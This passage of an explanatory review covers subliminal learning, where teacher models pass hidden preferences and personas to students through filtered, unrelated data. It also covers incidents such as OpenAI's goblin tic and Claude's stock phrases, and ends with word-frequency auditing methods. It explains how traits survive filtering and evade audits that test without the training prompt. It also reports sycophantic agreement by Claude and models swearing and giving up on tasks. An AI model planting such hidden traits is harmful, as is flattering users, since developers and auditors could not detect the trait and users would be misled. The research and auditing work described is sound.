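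| Intervention | Effect on the preference for cats |
|---|---|
| Remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the prompted teacher as it writes the numbers | Its students acquire almost none |
| Add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to a teacher with no cat prompt | Its students acquire the preference |
| Reset the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's values | The student loses more than half |
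| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model, with no training | The model shows the preference |

These results are good evidence that one direction accounts for much of the effect, but weaker evidence of exactly how much, because the researchers used different layers and steering strengths for different tests. They also acknowledge that the student's vector does not fully explain the effect in Qwen.

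This account explains why a student trained only to predict numbers would learn anything about cats. Blank and colleagues found that the original model gives each token of the cat-loving teacher's numbers a probability about 15% higher, on average, when the cat prompt is in its input. Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ instead of the prompt closes about a third of that gap, measured in log-probability. A student can therefore lower its loss on the numbers by learning to add the vector, which also makes it name cats when someone asks about animals.

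Students even learned random vectors, with no recognizable trait, that the researchers added to a teacher. A steering vector evidently affects unrelated text in arbitrary ways as well as meaningful ones. Filtering out every mention of cats removes the meaningful effects, but the student can still learn the vector from the arbitrary ones.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often $v_{\text{teacher}}$ made the original model name the animal with how often a trained student named it. The correlation was ρ = 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector did work, but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

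A developer could use this test before training any student, but a simpler one may work just as well. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar association in Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training. The association was no longer detectable once they controlled for how strongly each teacher expressed the preference. Their teachers acquired the preference by fine-tuning rather than from a prompt, so the comparison is indirect.

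Blank and colleagues found that whether students acquired the teacher's preference depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Students trained with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, acquired it, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not, even when they reached a similar loss. On the teacher's numbers, the gradient has a small but consistent component along $v_{\text{teacher}}$. A few of the LoRA weights have much larger gradients, which dominate the update under SGD. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the smaller component still affects the update.

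Adam seems to help, but it is not necessary. Nief and colleagues obtained similar transfer with SGD, as did Tang and colleagues with a much higher learning rate. Feng, Springer and colleagues, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), also obtained transfer with SGD when they had enough distinct examples.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) offers a further sign that a system prompt's effect is more than a steering vector. When a teacher received a trained steering vector instead of a system prompt, the researchers could recover that vector from its data, but the same procedure failed in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers.

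### What in the numbers carries the trait

Zur and colleagues, in *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025), look for the trait in particular tokens. A model computes scores for its entire vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't set every score independently. As Nief and colleagues explain the idea, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number such as "087". The owl-loving teacher then writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes more likely to write "owl".

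Entangled tokens do not seem to be the main way the preference transfers. Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), excluded them from the training data, and the preference still transferred. Blank and colleagues add that a cat-loving student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favorite animal. A student that had only become more likely to produce the word would sometimes give that answer.

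Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favorite animals would write different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same digit, which gives the student no information about the animal. When they left the divergence tokens out of the loss, the effect disappeared. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) largely supports their explanation. For most animals, training on the most influential non-divergence tokens did not reproduce the effect, although the explanation worked less well for OLMo.

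It is less clear which feature of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in their data with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling numbers among the teacher's responses removed most of the effect. Counting how often each number appears might therefore expose the trait in one model's data but miss it in another's.

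Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues give a more general account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). They represent each system prompt $s$ by a vector $\phi(s)$ and each pair of question $x$ and response $y$ by a vector $\psi(x, y)$, with roughly 10,000 dimensions, such that

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If $\varnothing$ stands for no system prompt, the effect of the prompt on a response is

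$$\log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(x, y) \rangle.$$

The left side, averaged over the prompted teacher's responses, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The responses therefore lean towards the owl prompt on average, even if each leans only slightly. These leanings add up over thousands of examples, and training moves the student's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$ towards $\phi(s)$, so the student behaves somewhat as if it had the prompt.

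If this account is right, a prompted teacher doesn't have to write the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing preference dataset and scored each pair of responses by how much a system prompt would increase a model's preference for the chosen one. They trained students on only the highest-scoring pairs. When the prompt was to answer in Spanish, the selected pairs contained no Spanish, yet students trained on them answered in Spanish. With other prompts, students acquired a fondness for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

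The accounts are largely compatible. Divergence tokens are places where a trait can change the data, the student learns a steering vector from those changes, and log-linearity explains why many small changes add up. The accounts disagree about transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues expect little of it because the arbitrary effects of a vector are specific to one model. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect some because they assume that the vectors $\psi(x, y)$ are roughly the same in every model. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture about the theory, present that assumption as a working hypothesis.

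### How much depends on the training recipe

Most experiments on open models train the student with LoRA, and Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Students named cats 39.0% of the time at rank 8, 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.4% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% for the original model. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Blank and colleagues also found none with full fine-tuning in three models, although a weaker form of the effect appeared when they steered the teacher directly.

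Feng and colleagues later corrected this result by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With tuned rates, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. When trained on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. These figures are close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported each setup at the learning rate that gave the most transfer.

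Their explanation is that constraints on training favor simple solutions, and adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them. Penalties that keep weight changes small made high-rank students acquire the preference more strongly. Full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly once the dataset was large enough, and Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. LoRA therefore favors the effect, but a developer cannot rule it out by avoiding LoRA.

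Training data can carry a trait that the usual training recipe fails to pass on to the student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that the number experiment is context distillation on unrelated questions. They recovered prompts naming the teacher's favorite animal from datasets that had barely changed Llama students. They then transferred the trait to such students by training only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, or by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing.

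A student can show a hidden trait much more often when it is tested with the system prompt used in its training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's short default prompt in the input. At the best adapter rank, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. Activating the adapter only at the tokens for the name "Qwen" produced most of the effect. The adapter had tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example. An auditor who tests the student only without a system prompt could therefore miss a hidden trait, and should also test it with its training prompt.

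On-policy distillation can also pass on a preference, even though the student writes the text. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary web text and trained them to match the token probabilities of a teacher that preferred a certain animal. The students still picked up the preference when text mentioning the animal was removed. Much of the signal was less hidden than in the number experiment, because it was in the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

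### Transfer between models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore limits the claim to models with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

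Blank and colleagues got similar results. Their Qwen2.5-7B teacher raised the rate of naming cats by 65.7 percentage points in students based on the same model. In students based on other sizes of Qwen2.5, the change ranged from -3.7 to +0.7 points. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from OLMo to Qwen, and transfer from Qwen to OLMo was negligible.

Larger experiments show that the boundary has exceptions. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models on filtered numbers and counted how many were more likely to name the animal than any control student.

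| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

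All these rates are well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point, although having one makes it far stronger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' general language ability, which a commercial developer would avoid.

Traits cross between models more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) prompted teachers to favor targets such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, then filtered their answers to general instructions to remove any reference to the target. Students from other model families acquired the preference in nearly every combination. This may not be the same phenomenon, though, because Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, so the filter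 had not removed all of its meaning.

Skills may be harder to pass between models than opinions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters when the two shared a base model. A Nemotron student trained on the same kind of data scored 9.5%, no better than its control, although direct training on the task could raise its score to 80.9%.

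The effect is strongest between closely related models, so a company that trains its next model on its current model's output has little reason to be reassured by the results on different model families.

### Ordinary persona and tone prompts

The prompts in these experiments emphasize a trait much more strongly than most prompts used to generate training data. The cat prompt used by Blank and colleagues includes the sentence "You think about cats all the time", and it accompanies every training example. A company's prompt is more likely to ask for short, friendly answers, and it may apply to only part of the data.

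Personas and styles can also pass from teacher to student through data that never mentions them. Blank and colleagues gave one teacher a pirate persona and another a love of haiku, then had both write only numbers. In the examples they report, the pirate's student introduced itself as "Captain Jack", and the haiku lover's student described a river in three short lines. When they steered teachers towards particular styles, pirate speech, Shakespearean language and concise answers passed to students through numbers, but Gen-Z slang and baby talk did not. The steered teachers had shown those last two styles less than 20% of the time.

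Concise answers are the most relevant case, because many real prompts ask for them. The result suggests that an ordinary tone instruction can pass through unrelated data if it changes the teacher's behavior strongly enough. The steering account gives some reason to expect tone to transfer more easily than detailed rules. An instruction to be cheerful shifts every answer in much the same way, which a single vector can imitate, whereas an instruction to offer a refund only within 30 days affects different questions differently, so a single vector would capture it poorly. None of these studies tested that comparison directly.

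In most real datasets, a persona's traces are visible in the text, so the student can learn them without a hidden signal. Hidden signals matter mainly after developers remove the visible traces. If the cheerful tutor's developers delete every response that ends in a pun, the remaining explanations still come from a teacher with the tutor prompt in its input. A student with the same base model as the teacher could learn some of the tutor's humor from those explanations.

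A model that rewrites training data to remove a visible trait can also introduce a hidden one. Blank and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that a teacher with a fondness for tigers can pass it on by paraphrasing an existing dataset, even when it is told to preserve the meaning and the results are strictly filtered. A developer who uses a model to remove one persona's style should therefore check that model's system prompt.

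The student's trait may also differ slightly from the one in the prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colors and found that preferences for similar colors tended to rise together. Sometimes the preference for a related color rose more than the preference for the teacher's color. An auditor looking for the tutor's puns should also look for teasing, exclamation marks and other signs of levity. Open-ended questions also help. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked to tell a story or describe a perfect weekend.

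## Public incidents: OpenAI's goblins and other cases

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately planted a trait in a model. In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, a habit from one persona spread by accident, and in April 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it thinks this happened. The account is unusually detailed, though the evidence is stronger for some steps in the explanation than for others.

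### How the goblins came to light

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

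The goblins became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained that the word was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

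$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. Some of this gap may arise because people who choose a nerdy assistant also ask more questions about fantasy games. But the concentration is evidence against the idea that the models had picked up a general internet trend, which OpenAI would have expected to spread more evenly.

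The public learned of the problem from an instruction meant to suppress it, which OpenAI had put in the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction in a blog entry of April 28. The model was not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo noted that the instruction appeared in the prompt twice.

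Outsiders started testing the models at once, and one test shows how easy such a habit is to miss. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about an hour of experiments with five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, using ten samples for each question. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post concludes that the habit was probably not left over from training on human feedback, and tentatively favours the theory that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

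OpenAI's own data suggested that the habit came from training after all. Ten samples are too few to reliably detect a habit like this, because a word that appears in 5% of responses will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time. One-word answers also leave no room for a metaphor. A commenter on the post, who had asked for a wry sense of humor in their settings, reported that goblins and tiny hats came up every other turn in one conversation.

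### The prompt invited play and the reward favored creatures

The Nerdy prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". It told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The published text doesn't mention goblins or any other creature, although OpenAI left out parts of the prompt. The prompt explains why the model was playful, but not why its playfulness so often involved goblins.

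OpenAI looked at the model's reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the rollouts with either word.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favoring creatures. If the reward had no real tendency to favor creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favor them about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if OpenAI had suspected this one reward in advance, but weaker evidence if OpenAI picked it out of a long list because it looked unusual.

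The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Two rollouts for the same task share a topic, but the one with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and that playfulness may have raised the score. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the response, but it reports no such test. Whether the word or the playfulness was responsible matters for fixing the reward, but much less for the spread of the tic, because reinforcement learning typically makes all the words in a high-scoring response more likely, including those that didn't raise the score.

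### The habit without the prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. To check whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked the rate of goblin and gremlin mentions during training, both with the prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This is what we would expect if training made the words more likely everywhere, instead of tying them more closely to the prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of a word in some context before training and $p'$ its probability afterwards. Suppose training adds the same amount $\delta$ to the word's log-odds in every context:

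$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta.$$

For a rare word, this gives $p' \approx e^{\delta} p$. The rate grows by the same factor in every context, whatever its starting value. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when the Nerdy prompt was present, the rate would have risen with the prompt and stayed flat without it.

The parallel rise is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that the habit transferred from the persona to the model's ordinary behavior. But another part of the training could have raised both rates. A control run with the same model and training but no Nerdy reward could rule this out, and OpenAI doesn't report one. OpenAI is suitably cautious, saying only that the evidence "suggests" the wider behavior came from the Nerdy training.

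### The feedback loop

OpenAI thinks the habit then grew through a loop in which one model's output became training data for the next stage. It lists five steps and gives stronger evidence for some than for others.

| Step | What OpenAI reports about the goblins |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed a reward to encourage the Nerdy personality |
| Some rewarded responses contain a distinctive tic | The reward favored responses with creatures in 76.2% of datasets |
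| The tic appears more often in rollouts | Mentions rose during training, with and without the prompt |
| Developers use rollouts for SFT | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins, but OpenAI doesn't trace them to particular rollouts |
| The model produces the tic more readily | GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on cleaned data |

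OpenAI measured the reward's bias toward creature words and the rise in mentions, and it inferred that reusing the model's output made the habit stronger. Its search of GPT-5.5's SFT data supports that inference because it found "many" examples containing the words. OpenAI gives no count, however, so these could be a tiny share of a very large dataset. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

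This kind of loop can turn a small preference into a large one. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses mention goblins, and that developers are 1.5 times as likely to keep those responses for training as the others. Goblins appear in 1.49% of the kept responses. If each new model reproduces the rate in its training data, and developers select its responses in the same way, the rate reaches 7.1% after five rounds of selection.

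The rate of goblin mentions can also rise without anyone selecting for it, through the averaging described earlier. If 2.5% of the training data were Nerdy responses with the prompt deleted, and these had 78 times the usual rate, the student would mention goblins $1 + 0.025 \times 77 \approx 2.9$ times as often as the model does without the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's SFT data came from the Nerdy personality or whether the prompt was still attached, so we can't tell how much averaging contributed.

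### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in small open models, where they could control the training. They had Qwen3-4B answer thousands of varied questions under a prompt that combined the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include the word "Goblin", and kept only the answers that included it. They then fine-tuned models on these answers with different system prompts in the training records, and counted mentions of goblins under the training prompt and under others. None of the prompts in the table asked for goblins, and the figures are averages over three of those prompts.

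| Training | Goblins with that persona's prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the training records kept the persona's prompt and the model had no earlier goblin training, it rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. But once a model mentioned goblins by default, more training under a persona raised the rate under other prompts too, from 46.4% to 68.0%.

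If this result carries over to OpenAI's models, it would help explain why goblin mentions increased from one model generation to the next. ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins more often after GPT-5.1, so the effects of later training under the Nerdy prompt would have been less likely to stay confined to that prompt. The result also suggests that keeping the generating prompt in the training record is a better safeguard for a fresh model than for one with a long training history. But Zhao and colleagues trained only on examples that contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used a reward that merely favoured goblins, so the percentages can't be applied to OpenAI's models.

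The choice of prompt also mattered. When the training records carried the generic line "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39.4% of Qwen's responses and 50.5% of Llama's under other prompts. To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each of 15 prompts moved a model's activations from their usual state before fine-tuning. They did this for four habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests. Habits learned under prompts that moved the activations further tended to stay more closely tied to those prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. If this explanation is right, a mild tone instruction could be riskier than a pirate persona because it leaves the model closer to its usual state.

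### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model the company relied on the instruction in the Codex prompt.

OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins to retiring the Nerdy personality. The drop could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If everyone who used Nerdy had switched to an ordinary personality, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 is more informative, because it never had that personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison.

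OpenAI gives no figures for how well the new reward and the filtering worked, and there seem to be no public goblin counts for later models. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the creature instruction, so outsiders can compare GPT-5.5's behavior with and without that instruction. The LessWrong test was an earlier, similar comparison that used the whole Codex prompt. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times without the prompt and "Good" all ten times with it. The prompt contains much more than the creature instruction, so that instruction may not be the reason for the change.

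OpenAI has continued to use instructions to control other tics. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes OpenAI's guide to its later model GPT-6 Astra, which tends to repeat the same phrases across sessions. The guide recommends telling the model to avoid a list of these phrases, including "delve into" and "it's worth noting". Such a list addresses the habit when the model is used, but doesn't show where the habit came from.

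### Claude's stock phrases

Anthropic's Claude models also have tics, which users have documented more fully than Anthropic has. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces two that became notorious among users of the coding agent Claude Code.

In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether it should delete a piece of code. The user typed "Yes please", and the agent replied, "You're absolutely right!" The user had given an instruction and made no claim that could be right or wrong. By September, someone had built a website that counted how many times a day Claude produced the phrase.

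Jadhav points to a plausible cause of this phrase. A 2023 Anthropic paper found that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that agreed with them, and that models trained on those choices learned to agree. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, it said the training had targeted sycophancy, and by the new year users were complaining about other words. Jadhav doesn't claim that the release ended the phrase. The 2023 paper describes a general tendency, and nobody has publicly traced this phrase to specific training examples.

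The other tic is "load-bearing", which Claude Opus 4.7 applied to functions, paragraphs and much else. By one user's count, Opus 4.6 used it about once in every 20,000 words, and Opus 4.7 used it 24 times as often. Jadhav accepts that a single count is weak evidence for the exact factor but has no doubt that there was a jump, because so many people complained. That seems reasonable, though complaints are a poor measure of how large the jump was, since people notice a word more once they have heard it is a tic.

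No public explanation for "load-bearing" is as good as the one for "You're absolutely right". A reward could have favored it, as with the goblins, or it could have come from an earlier model's output or from a prompt used to generate training data that asked for vivid technical writing. Users who wrote rules against the word in their instruction files reported that it kept appearing, including in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This suggests that the habit is in the weights, but doesn't show how it got there.

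Some of the odd vocabulary in Claude Code comes from the program rather than the model. While the agent works, the screen shows a word such as "Flibbertigibbeting", which the program picks at random from a fixed list of about 185. An auditor who collects text from a product has to remove such strings before counting anything. Other strings may come from either the program or the model. Claude Code has a setting that adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to a programmer's record of changes, and several users have reported that the model types the line itself when the setting is off. The model may have learned this from text in which the program had added the line, but the reports don't establish that.

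Habits can also be structural, and a list of forbidden phrases won't catch those. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user compared fictional dialogue from several GPT-5 models. Characters written by GPT-5.6 kept correcting each other's wording or arguing over what someone had meant. Earlier models did this too, but in GPT-5.6 the pattern seemed to shape whole conversations, and it persisted even when the user's prompt described and forbade it. This is one person's reading of one set of samples, and the cause of the pattern is unknown.

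### The rise in swearing

In autumn 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI noticed that some models swear in their reasoning, the text they write before answering or between actions, which most users never see. *Inkling 2 Small* (Vals AI, 2026) reported that the Thinking Machines Lab model of that name wrote "fuck" in 50 of 2,655 runs. The model wrote the word 316 times in total, but 241 of those came from two runs that had gone badly wrong, so the number of runs is the better measure.

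In Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), Connor Frank widened the search to 200,353 runs by 102 models and found swearing in 14 of the models, all released on or after July 16, 2026. The 44 older models did not swear once in 60,949 runs. About half of those wrote too little reasoning to be very informative, but the other 21 accounted for 38,080 of the runs.

The change is clearest between Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April, and V2.6 Pro, released in September. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the older version swore in none of 198 runs and the newer one in 19 of 198. On a set of code migration tasks, the counts were none of 140 and 42 of 260. Something Xiaomi changed between the versions must be responsible, but the runs can't show whether it was the training data, the rewards or just longer reasoning.

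Frank doesn't fully understand the cause. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports his working theory that developers now train models on harder tasks. A model that keeps hitting dead ends may start writing like the frustrated people whose text it learned from. The theory fits the success rates, which were 12% for runs with swearing and 39% for all runs.

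Difficulty alone can't explain the swearing, though. MiMo V2.5 Pro faced the same terminal tasks as its successor without swearing, and most of the newer models in the search never swore either. The theory holds only if training on hard tasks also changes what a model writes when it is stuck, and nobody has published a test of that. Swearing also predates July 2026, since TechSpot mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge and gave up.

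The most interesting pair for an audit of synthetic data is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Ember-1, a version of it that the company Fireworks trained to do the same work with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Although it was trained to write less, Ember-1 swore in 31 of 1,676 runs, nearly four times the rate of Kimi K3, which swore in 19 of 3,771.

The fourfold difference in swearing between Kimi K3 and Ember-1 could mean that further training amplified a habit of the parent model, as the feedback loop would predict. Unless the two models attempted the same mix of tasks, part of the difference could also come from the tasks, because swearing depends heavily on them. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 133 of its 198 runs on ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, and in only about 4% of its runs on everything else. A fair comparison would use the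 same tasks for both models and would also examine the text on which Fireworks trained Ember-1.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word in a casual chat about a television series. The article connects this with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which treats avoiding profanity as a default that the context of a conversation can override. The Model Spec therefore allows swearing in some conversations, but it doesn't explain why swearing became more common. The writer doesn't know whether OpenAI intended the change.

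None of these reports links the swearing to a system prompt. A persona is also a less natural explanation for the swearing than for the goblins, because the goblins clustered around a persona, while most of the swearing appears when a run is going badly.

### Models that give another company's name

Some models' responses identify them as another company's product. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, for example, users found that its responses sometimes identified it as ChatGPT. It is reasonable to suspect from this that the developers trained on ChatGPT's output, but people often treat it as proof. The developers may have collected ChatGPT responses deliberately, but the model could also have learned the name in other ways, such as from web pages where people had posted their ChatGPT conversations.

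The teacher's name is even weaker evidence about a generating prompt. A teacher may give its name because a system prompt told it to, or because it learned in training to do so in every conversation. An auditor with access to the teacher can find out which by asking who it is with and without the prompt.

An auditor with access to the data can also search it for the name and check whether the matches come from one batch of synthetic responses or from all over the web. Finding no matches is less conclusive when the teacher and the student share a base model, because the student may have learned the name from data that never mentions it. This happened with the pirate teacher's student, which called itself "Captain Jack".

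## Finding tics by tracking word frequencies

In most of the public incidents, someone noticed an odd word and then counted it. An auditor can also start by counting every word, then examine the ones whose rates stand out. The auditor chooses a baseline dataset, counts how many responses in each set contain each word or phrase, and scores the differences. A comparison of 50,000 words will turn up some large differences by chance, so the threshold has to allow for the number of words tested. The auditor then splits the results by generating prompt, task and model version to see where the excess occurs.

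### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline brings out some habits and conceals others.

| Baseline | Habits that stand out | Habits that don't |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Those that grew since that version | Those that both versions share |
| Responses to similar questions under other prompts | Those of one generating prompt | The teacher's own |
| Human writing in the same genre | Those of language models in general | Those that people have picked up from models |

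Human writing is a poor baseline for tracing a habit to one prompt. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2025) found that models from one family often favor the same words and grammatical forms. A word that appears more often in a dataset than in human writing may therefore be common across the teacher's model family.

The baseline also has to match the data's genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted self-correcting phrases such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" in text by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and human speakers 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. A single baseline for all genres would have combined the models' overuse in speeches with their underuse in answers. The match is still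 imperfect because the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

### Scoring a difference

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, looked for the words that best distinguished Democratic from Republican senators in speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, "to" and "the" ranked near the top, because a small chance fluctuation in a very common word produces a large difference in rate. When they divided the rates instead, rare words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", an informative word, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4. Deleting common words beforehand doesn't solve the first problem, since it would also delete "her", which matters in that debate.

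Their solution is to divide each difference by its uncertainty. Suppose a word appears $y_A$ times among the $n_A$ words of set A, and $y_B$ times among the $n_B$ words of set B. The log-odds ratio is

$$\hat\delta = \log\frac{y_A+\alpha}{n_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha} \;-\; \log\frac{y_B+\alpha}{n_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha}.$$

The pseudo-count $\alpha$ comes from a Dirichlet prior, which is a starting assumption about how common each word is. The sum of the pseudo-counts over the vocabulary is $\alpha_0$. The prior works roughly as if the auditor had already seen the word $\alpha$ times in each set, so a word missing from one set doesn't get an infinite score. A common choice is to make each pseudo-count proportional to the word's frequency in a large background corpus.

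For a word that makes up a small part of both sets, the variance and the z-score are approximately

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{y_A+\alpha} + \frac{1}{y_B+\alpha}, \qquad z = \frac{\hat\delta}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a word appears 120 times in a million words of new data and 40 times in a million words of baseline, and the pseudo-counts are negligible. The log-odds ratio is about log 3, or 1.1. The variance is 1/120 + 1/40 = 0.033, so σ is 0.18 and z is about 6.0. Adding a pseudo-count of 10 to each count lowers the log-odds ratio to 0.96 and z to 5.7.

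A z-score of 2 would usually count as significant, but if an auditor tested 50,000 words at the 5% level and none of them really differed, about 2,500 would still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the significance level to one in a million and raises the z-score threshold to about 4.9. The word in the example passes easily. If the auditor repeats the comparison for each of 20 generating prompts, there are a million tests and the threshold rises to about 5.5, while each comparison has fewer responses to draw on.

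The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words, which suits an audit in which someone will read examples of each one anyway. Small studies need a correction too. Boggia tested seven genres and got p-values of 0.03 for speeches and 0.05 for informal answers, but acknowledges that neither would remain significant after correction.

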